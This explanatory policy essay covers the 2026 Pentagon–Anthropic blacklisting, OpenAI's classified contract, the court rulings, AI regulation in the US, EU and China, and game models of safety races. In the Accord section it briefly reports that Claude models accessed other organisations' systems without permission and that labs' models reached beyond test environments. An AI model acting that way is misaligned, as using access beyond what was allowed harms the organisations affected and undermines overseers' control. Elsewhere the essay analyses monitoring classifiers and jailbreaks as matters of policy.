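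The designation went much further than ending a contract. If the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would have lost a deal worth at most $200 million, and defence contractors could have kept using Claude in their own work. The designation also covered contractors' use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems. American officials had mostly used such measures against companies they suspected of exposing the country to foreign spying or sabotage, such as the Russian security firm Kaspersky.

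### What OpenAI agreed to

On 27 February, within hours of the announcement against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Two of them are close to the limits that Anthropic had just been punished for keeping. OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

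Much of the published contract repeats existing rules. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control of a particular weapon, this term doesn't prevent the Pentagon from using the models to direct it independently. The original surveillance term similarly ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but tied the limit to existing legal authorities.

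OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon couldn't loosen the limits by changing its rules. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, which suggests the 2023 version continues to apply, but the references to "applicable law" and "Department policy" have no dates. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, but the company would have to argue for it.

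OpenAI's technical controls probably matter more. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates and updates the classifiers, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help the government use the models. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on "edge" devices, meaning hardware in the field such as drones. This is persuasive for a drone that must keep fighting when an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a distant data centre could choose the target and send the order. OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers and staff to notice this use.

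The agreement caused a backlash, mainly over domestic surveillance. City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitting that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March the company published two additional terms. One bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The other extends the ban to deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data, closing the gap that the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases had exposed.

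The word "intentionally" is still open to dispute. An agency that monitors a foreigner abroad also collects messages from Americans who write to that person, and it could say it never intended to monitor them. Altman also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. The two published terms don't mention those agencies, and OpenAI says a new agreement could allow them to use its services. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's "muddled messaging" that week raised further questions about how far it would go for the government.

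OpenAI could end the contract if the Pentagon broke it, but it would first have to discover the breach inside a classified system, and then be willing to risk the treatment Anthropic received. OpenAI seems to have seen the danger in that precedent. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms.

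### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its opinions, though it doesn't require the government to buy from its critics.

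On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which Hegseth had made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a national security risk. The 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product, so the government could rely on the law without showing that Anthropic was working for an enemy.

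Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning has some merit, because a supplier that can change a model after delivery could, in principle, make it refuse an order in the middle of an operation. But the same reasoning applies to OpenAI, which runs its models on its own cloud and updates the classifiers at its discretion. The Pentagon might answer that it trusts a company that accepted its terms more than one that rejected them, in which case the risk comes from the disagreement over terms as much as from the technology.

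On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had allowed him to act immediately on grounds of urgent national security.

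Because the courts ruled on separate designations, neither decision cancels the other. Anthropic's victory in California doesn't return Claude to the Pentagon while the Washington ruling stands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear the Washington case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee that Anthropic wins.

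### What the exclusion cost the Pentagon

A state that accepts the race argument should be reluctant to give up a leading model. Hegseth's target was to deploy new models within 30 days of release, but excluding Anthropic meant deploying none of its models.

The best public evidence that the Pentagon loses something by removing Claude comes from insiders and a senior Pentagon official, who told Axios that Claude was ahead of its competitors. Some of the insiders may have had their own reasons to praise Claude, but the removal order fits their accounts. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove a product it had just called a significant risk, and it would have had little reason to wait that long if nobody depended on it.

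Part of the Pentagon may have kept using Claude. In April, Axios reported that the NSA, which belongs to the Department of War, was using Claude Mythos Preview despite the designation. If an intelligence agency judged that it needed the model, fully enforcing the exclusion would have hurt its work. That judgment would also be hard to reconcile with the claim that the model endangered the department's systems.

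The harm to the Pentagon from losing Claude has probably fallen since. Rivals have had nine months to learn from classified work, and the insiders expected them to need only some months. Using several suppliers also makes the military less vulnerable to the failure of any one model. But the Pentagon could have had that benefit by adding OpenAI and keeping Claude, without the blacklisting.

The Pentagon's gain is less clear. If Amodei was right that the two limits hadn't held back military use, removing them did not speed up adoption in early 2026. The Pentagon would benefit later if commanders want to use AI in ways that Anthropic would have forbidden. Hegseth may also have cared more about establishing that suppliers don't set conditions than about either use. That is a reason to reject supplier limits, but it has little to do with being in a race.

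### Who should set limits on military use

The best case for the government starts with accountability. Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can investigate the armed forces or cut their budget, but they have no such power over an AI company. If suppliers could decide which lawful operations to support, a few executives would control part of the country's military policy and could change it for commercial reasons. Companies would also choose different limits, so what a unit was allowed to do would depend on which company had won its contract.

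Commanders also have a practical objection. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" have unclear boundaries, and if the supplier interprets them, an officer may not know until the last moment whether a particular use counts as either. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a conservative website's favourable account of the September ruling, Eastman (2026) takes Hegseth's central point to be that the Pentagon needn't rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

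These are good reasons for the Pentagon to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but they don't justify stopping contractors from using Claude in the department's systems. When Google decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, the Pentagon gave the work to other companies and didn't blacklist Google. The democratic argument for "any lawful use" is also weaker than it appears. Congress never voted for the term. An appointed secretary set it in a memorandum. The secretary answers to an elected president but can also rewrite many of the rules that the term leaves in place.

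Part of the case for the supplier is that legislation is slow. Congress hasn't decided whether agencies may use AI to compile profiles of millions of people from purchased data. If a company agrees to every lawful use, agencies can start before anyone has debated the question, and a programme is harder to stop once it is running. A supplier's refusal keeps the old limits in place for a while and makes the disagreement public, as Anthropic's did.

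Suppliers also know things about their models that their customers don't. Suppose a targeting system scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are enemy missile launchers. It recognises 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers. Even at that accuracy, the system would flag about 10 launchers and 100 other vehicles, so roughly nine in ten of its targets would be wrong. A person who checks each alert could reject most of the mistakes, so a developer that has seen its model make such errors has good grounds for insisting on that check.

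The armed forces can run their own tests, often with more realistic conditions and secret data, so the developer doesn't always know best how reliable a model is. The developer's knowledge matters more when the buyer tests less, and Hegseth has halved the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office. Once a model makes fewer errors than soldiers do, a supplier needs a reason other than reliability to refuse.

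Doubts about reliability don't justify the ban on surveillance, because the better a model is at compiling profiles of Americans, the more reason there is to worry. Anthropic based this ban on a judgement about politics and civil liberties, on which it has no special expertise, but it can still decline to take part. Drug companies have long restricted sales of their products for executions, and Pfizer did so in 2016 although executions were lawful in many American states. The states looked for other drugs and methods.

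Supplier limits are a fragile protection because they bind only the supplier's own customers. If OpenAI or xAI will do what Anthropic won't, the surveillance can go ahead with a slightly worse model. A company can also drop its limits whenever it likes, and Anthropic had already loosened some of its own. A statute would last longer and cover every supplier. If Congress banned mass profiling of Americans, or required a human decision before an AI-directed attack, an "any lawful use" clause would not cover uses that broke those laws. A statute would also answer the government's objection, since elected officials would have set the rule.

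### Whether the dispute rewarded fewer limits

In the week of 27 February, Anthropic lost its place at the Pentagon after insisting on two contractual bans, while OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and got a classified contract the same day. Competitors could conclude that refusing the Pentagon's terms risks losing its business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A smaller company that depends on defence contracts would find it very hard to refuse.

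But OpenAI's winning offer also had limits. It kept control of its classifiers, refused to supply models for edge devices and published three red lines. The clearest difference was that Anthropic wanted the contract to forbid two uses even if they were lawful, while OpenAI signed terms that mostly followed the law and relied on technical controls for the rest. Days later, the Pentagon accepted stricter wording on surveillance, including a ban on tracking Americans with purchased data, even though such tracking might well have been lawful. It was evidently willing to accept some limits from a supplier it wanted to work with.

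OpenAI made those changes because of public criticism, so customers and the public can also penalise a company for having too few limits. That pressure worked within three days, but it depended on OpenAI publishing part of its contract. Companies don't face the same pressure over terms that stay secret.

Anthropic's limits seem to have done little lasting harm to its business outside the Pentagon. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported on 27 October that GSA had signed an expanded deal for Claude while the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court. She described Anthropic as apparently on solid terms with officials elsewhere in the government, and the Department of Health and Human Services had given it a contract without competition. A developer that earns most of its money from private customers can also afford to lose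 the Pentagon's business, and Anthropic's revenue and valuation kept rising after the blacklisting.

If the government blacklisted Anthropic for its public statements, as the California ruling suggests, a company could keep the same limits and avoid blacklisting by negotiating quietly. Competitors who read the case that way have a reason to hide their disagreements with the Pentagon. Congress and the public would then know less about what the armed forces want to do with AI.

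## The competitiveness case against AI regulation

The usual objection to limiting AI by law, instead of leaving limits to suppliers, is that this would slow American companies down while Chinese companies carried on.

People who make this case first argue that regulation slows developers down. Engineers who write reports for a regulator aren't working on the next model, and a release that waits for approval gives competitors a chance to catch up. Rules also vary from place to place, so one product may need several sets of tests and legal reviews. A foreign rival without these burdens gains an advantage, even if each burden is small.

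Small firms should suffer most, because many compliance costs are the same whatever a company's size. Suppose a law costs every developer $2 million a year. A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would spend a fifth of it on compliance. Anthropic, at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, would take in $2 million in about 16 minutes. A big developer may welcome a rule that keeps small competitors out. Advocates of this view also warn that legislators are guessing which risks will matter, and that a law aimed at the wrong risks can be hard to repeal.

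### From the Action Plan to the order against state laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter ban and then abandoned it because she thought it would still leave children and musicians unprotected.

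Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), the administration's best-known statement of the race argument. Its more than 90 recommendations included repealing federal rules that held back AI and considering a state's "AI regulatory climate" before giving it AI-related funding. But the plan also called for CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, and for more research into how models work and how to control them.

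On 11 December 2025, Trump tried again to stop the states from regulating AI. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list the most onerous laws, and the states on its list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Trump asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centres, and the states' own purchase and use of AI.

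An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states kept legislating. New York's governor signed a law on frontier AI eight days after the order, and California's signed two bills on independent auditing in September 2026. Colorado did soften its law, which Trump had singled out. In May 2026 it replaced its duties on "high-risk" systems with a requirement to tell people when a company uses AI in decisions on matters such as jobs or housing. Local businesses had also opposed the old law, so Colorado might have changed it without the order.

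The complaint about a patchwork of laws has some force, but it supports a single rule, which could be strict. OpenAI proposed something like this in June 2026. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the plan as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into a federal framework. California and New York also wrote similar laws for frontier developers, so a company that complies with one has done much of the work of complying with the other. Trump wanted a standard that was both national and "minimally burdensome", but the patchwork is a reason only to make it national.

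### The partial turn of 2026

The administration's approach began to change after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company kept it from the public. In May, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this "a sharp change" from trying to beat China by innovating without guardrails.

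Trump then shelved, revived and signed an order on early government access to new models. In the first draft, companies would have given the government access up to 90 days before release. CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the companies had pushed for 14 days. It also relayed reports that David Sacks phoned Trump to warn that the measure would hurt the United States in its race with China. Trump dropped the draft on 21 May. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, brought it back. The article also reports that executives at several of the largest AI firms told officials they couldn't put off an order forever. Trump signed it on 2 June, with the period cut to 30 days.

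Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". These partners get the model before the public does, so the public could wait longer than the 30 days that news reports described. Participation is voluntary, and Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence.

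Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to require a licence anyway. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, on 9 June. The Miami Herald quoted a person close to the company as saying that officials had tested and approved the model. Amazon and other companies then warned that users could get around its safeguards. On 12 June the department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down. Officials let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), but Fable 5 took longer to return.

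OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman had told his staff this was "not our preferred long term model". Officials cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Later that month, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that the government now also had to approve the lists of companies that got early access to the developers' cyber models.

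The White House says it doesn't approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disputes this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that after the treatment of Anthropic no developer could safely refuse. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, but objects that the administration acted without a law from Congress and never published the framework it reportedly finished in August. Officials could use secret criteria to favour a friendly company or punish a critic.

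### The Accord on Super Intelligence

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Anthropic counted four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its four commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the first deadlines, which the companies agreed with the White House in December.

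| Commitment | First deadlines |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems | Announce a plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December |
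| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | Aim to meet by 31 January |

The Accord creates no legal or regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. A company that misses a deadline may be embarrassed but won't be fined, and there is no deadline for the auditors' finished work. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes a vague reference to future laws. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Sacks celebrated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

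Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), that voluntary commitments like these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition asked for mandatory standards, independent audits and the freedom for states to go further. The Accord commits its signatories to independent audits, but lets each company choose and pay its own auditor.

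### The bills before Congress

Congress still has not passed a general law on frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

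Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the lightest bill, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which would give the administration's current practice a legal basis. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the first bill to deal directly with AI that improves itself. But most of its measures would start only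 18 months after it passed. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, models would by then handle tasks more than 20 times as long as today's.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, a year after Trump made overriding such laws a national priority. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two bills have none. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

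### Racing and regulating at once

In 2026 the same administration insisted on winning the race while making companies wait to release their best models, and Sacks thought it couldn't do both. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, he called the news "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) had warned in June that limits on American releases could help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models.

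Moonshot's K3 is weak evidence for the competitiveness argument. It came out about five weeks after the controls on Anthropic began, so Moonshot must have done most of the work before then. By November the best American models were well ahead of it. The United States clearly kept its lead through a few months of supervised releases, though that is too short a period to judge the effect of several years.

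The controls did have drawbacks, some of which came from the lack of settled rules. OpenAI's executives pointed out on 26 June that the voluntary framework didn't exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Government and industry also had no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. A source told Axios for *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) that with such a scale, the government might not have needed export controls on Anthropic. CAISI would be the natural body to write one, but its operating budget was $15 million, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out the Action Plan.

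Supporters of deregulation can reply that legislators acting early would probably have written the wrong rules. The Biden administration's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, required companies to share test results, but it didn't settle how bad a jailbreak had to be before the government stepped in. Still, officials who had read those results for two years would have been better prepared to judge that. Regulation at home also helped diplomacy. WIRED reports that Bessent's talks with China about a shared framework for advanced AI were on hold until Washington settled its own policy.

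### What compliance costs

The best-known estimates of compliance costs are forecasts for the European Union's AI Act, made before anyone had to comply. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that meeting the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5 and 9 percent of the system's value. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes heavy technology regulation, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that the law would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 percent. Researchers at CEPS, whose cost figures he had used, replied that he had applied the costs of high-risk systems far too widely.

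Frontier developers don't seem to have published what compliance costs them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework, disclose how they assessed new models and report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The full duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so they would not cover the start-up with $10 million. If a company of Anthropic's size put 100 people on compliance at $1 million each, it would spend about 0.15 percent of its revenue at the current pace. The real figure is probably lower, because these companies already publish safety frameworks and test results. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly says that many parts of a national safety framework already exist.

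However, skilled people are scarcer than money. A researcher who spends a month documenting tests can't spend that month looking for faults, so a badly designed law could delay models and also make them less safe.

A review before release can cost much less time than its length suggests. If a company would have waited *t* days anyway between finishing a model and releasing it, a review of *r* days that starts when the model is finished adds

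**max(0, r − t) days.**

A 30-day review of Mythos Preview could have fitted into the six weeks between its first known use inside Anthropic and its announcement, while a 90-day review would have delayed the announcement by about seven weeks. Such a long gap before an announcement is unusual, and a company that releases models as soon as they are ready would be delayed by the full 30 days. But it could keep using the model for its own research during the review, and Chinese companies couldn't distil the model without access to it. A late release therefore delays customer access and revenue more than it delays American research.

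### Investment and release dates

The strongest evidence that technology rules can drive out businesses comes from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that the law caused about a third of the apps in Google's app store to exit, and that the number of new apps entering fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture investment in young European technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones. These results support the argument about small firms, but they are much weaker evidence about laws like California's, because GDPR applied to almost anyone who handled personal data.

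The AI Act's effect on investment is harder to isolate. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index, and less than $5 billion into AI in any European country. Most of the Act didn't apply yet, although investors may have anticipated it. Britain has no equivalent law and attracted only $4.5 billion, so Europe's shortage of capital must have other causes too. In California, frontier AI progress sped up during the first year of the state's frontier law. It is therefore hard to believe that the law slowed development much, but it is a light law, so this isn't evidence about the effects of stricter ones.

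Privacy law has delayed the release of AI products in Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Americans in March 2023 but to people in the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025. Europeans went without the products for months, which matters if the race is to adopt AI, but both companies kept developing their models.

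### What China requires of its own companies

China regulates generative AI, so the claim that rivals face no rules is false in its case. Since August 2023, its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the public. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its developer must file details of its algorithms with the government. Developers must use lawfully obtained training data, uphold "core socialist values" and stop generating illegal content when they find it. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

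A technical standard from 2024 turned these duties into tests. The developer had to check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data and discard any source in which more than 5 percent of the material was illegal or harmful. It also had to write at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to give acceptable answers to 90 percent of a sample. Another set of at least 500 questions covered topics the model should decline, and the model had to refuse at least 95 percent of them. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered with the national regulator. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

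These rules have probably delayed releases. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, once it had approval. Chinese developers nonetheless stayed fairly close to the American frontier over the following years. Either the rules slowed them only a little, or they would have been closer without the rules.

The Chinese rules exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so research can continue without approval. The rules also mainly protect the Communist Party's control over information, so a model can pass the tests on forbidden topics and still be good at breaking into computer networks. The competitiveness case is therefore much stronger when it is limited to catastrophic risks, on which China doesn't bind its developers and a strict American law would bind American ones. This is especially true for open-weight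 models, which Americans can download from a Chinese company that American regulators can't easily punish.

### What Europe postponed and what it kept

The EU passed the AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law in the world, and then delayed much of it to help its companies compete. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had argued in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that regulation was holding back European technology firms. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed a delay two months later. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit, policing and public benefits now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, start in August 2028, a year later than planned.

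There was also a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. Without them, a firm might have paid for tests that regulators later rejected. But the delay means that people wrongly denied benefits by a faulty system will lack the Act's protections for another 16 months.

The duties on developers of general-purpose models stayed on schedule and have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three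 percent of Anthropic's annual turnover would be about $2 billion at its current pace. The maximum penalty under California's law is $1 million per violation.

Europe relaxed the rules for people who use AI and kept those for people who build frontier models, which is the reverse of what a race to build the best model would require. This is partly because most frontier developers are American, so Europe has few of its own to protect. European governments worry more about firms that are slow to adopt AI.

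### Selling to allies

Some critics think the United States can lose customers because of weak regulation. In July 2025, Trump ordered a programme to export American AI, and he wanted other countries to adopt American standards and "governance models" along with the technology (White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). Sofi argues in *How Washington Is Losing the AI Race No One Is Tracking* (2025) that allies buy "legally compliant systems", and that American suppliers often lack the technical documentation European buyers need. Some public systems stay in use for 15 to 20 years, so a company that produces its documentation late could lose a customer for that long.

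Sofi's main example is a €12.3 million contract that Spain gave Huawei to manage police wiretap data. He writes that American technology was better but that Huawei had designed its bid around EU requirements. The example doesn't fit his argument well. The AI Act's high-risk duties hadn't started when Spain awarded the contract, so they can't have kept American suppliers out, and wiretap storage isn't mainly an AI product. Spain also cancelled a separate €10 million contract involving Huawei equipment in August 2025, citing strategic autonomy, which suggests that politics can matter more than documentation. Sofi also counts most defence systems as high-risk, but the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

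Sofi's broader point is stronger. American companies have to meet European rules to sell in Europe, so deregulation at home doesn't spare them the cost of complying. If American law required similar documents, they could prepare one set for both markets. Sofi also cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, in which a median of 53 percent of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI and 37 percent trusted the United States. The survey measured opinion, not purchases, but a minister who buys American AI has to defend the choice to those voters.

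Events in June 2026 gave foreign buyers a more concrete reason for caution. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that allies lost tools they used for cyber defence when Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Semafor found European officials frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. A published rule with clear criteria would have let buyers judge that risk before they bought.

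## Game models of a safety race, and an experiment that tested one

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every other company would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a mathematical model of why it is hard for companies to slow down together.

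In models like theirs, every developer would prefer a safer race. But when one developer takes more care, only that developer slows down, while all of them benefit from the lower risk of a catastrophe. So each takes less care than it would like all of them to take. These choices form an equilibrium, meaning that no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. The earlier example of two states that could keep or loosen a safeguard was a simple case. Models in which developers choose how much care to take can also show what makes a race more dangerous, but only under the models' assumptions. They are not evidence of how real companies behave.

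### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

**c − s**

builds its AI first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team builds a safe AI, the losers each get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

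Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *μ* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, disaster never happens and each team wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.82, it wins about two thirds of the time and avoids disaster in 82 percent of those cases, which raises its expected payoff to about 0.54. Its rival then has a reason to cut safety too.

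Once both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, neither gains by cutting safety further. If a team lowered its safety by another 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5, so this would add 0.005 to its expected payoff. But the cut would also raise the risk of disaster by 0.01 in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which would subtract 0.005. The chance of disaster is now 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both had kept complete safety.

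In general, *n* teams that don't know anyone's capability choose a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. The table changes one feature of the example at a time, using formulas from Armstrong and colleagues.

| Change to the example | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Three teams instead of two | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% |
| Enmity of 0.75 instead of 1 | 33% |
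| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% |
| Capability matters more (*μ* = 1.5) | 25% |
| Each team knows its own capability | 67% |
| Every team knows every team's capability | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win at any given safety level, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Lower enmity (*e*) makes the race safer because teams mind losing to a rival less. A politician who says that whoever wins AI wins is, in effect, claiming that *e* is close to 1.

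Information has a more surprising effect, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the runner-up, and its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.8 gives 0.8. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead leaves room for safety. But as in the earlier example of two states, racing doesn't widen a lead if the rival speeds up just as much.

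Some of these results have exceptions. If each team already knows its own capability, making all capabilities public lowers the risk from 56 to 42 percent at an enmity of 0.5. Adding teams can also make the race safer if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner is then likely to be a very capable team, which has no need to take risks.

The model simplifies a lot. Teams choose their safety level once and can't adjust it after seeing what other teams do. They also know exactly how much risk each cut in safety adds, which no real developer knows.

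### Gan's model of three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race among three AI labs. The race covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for making its models more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers.

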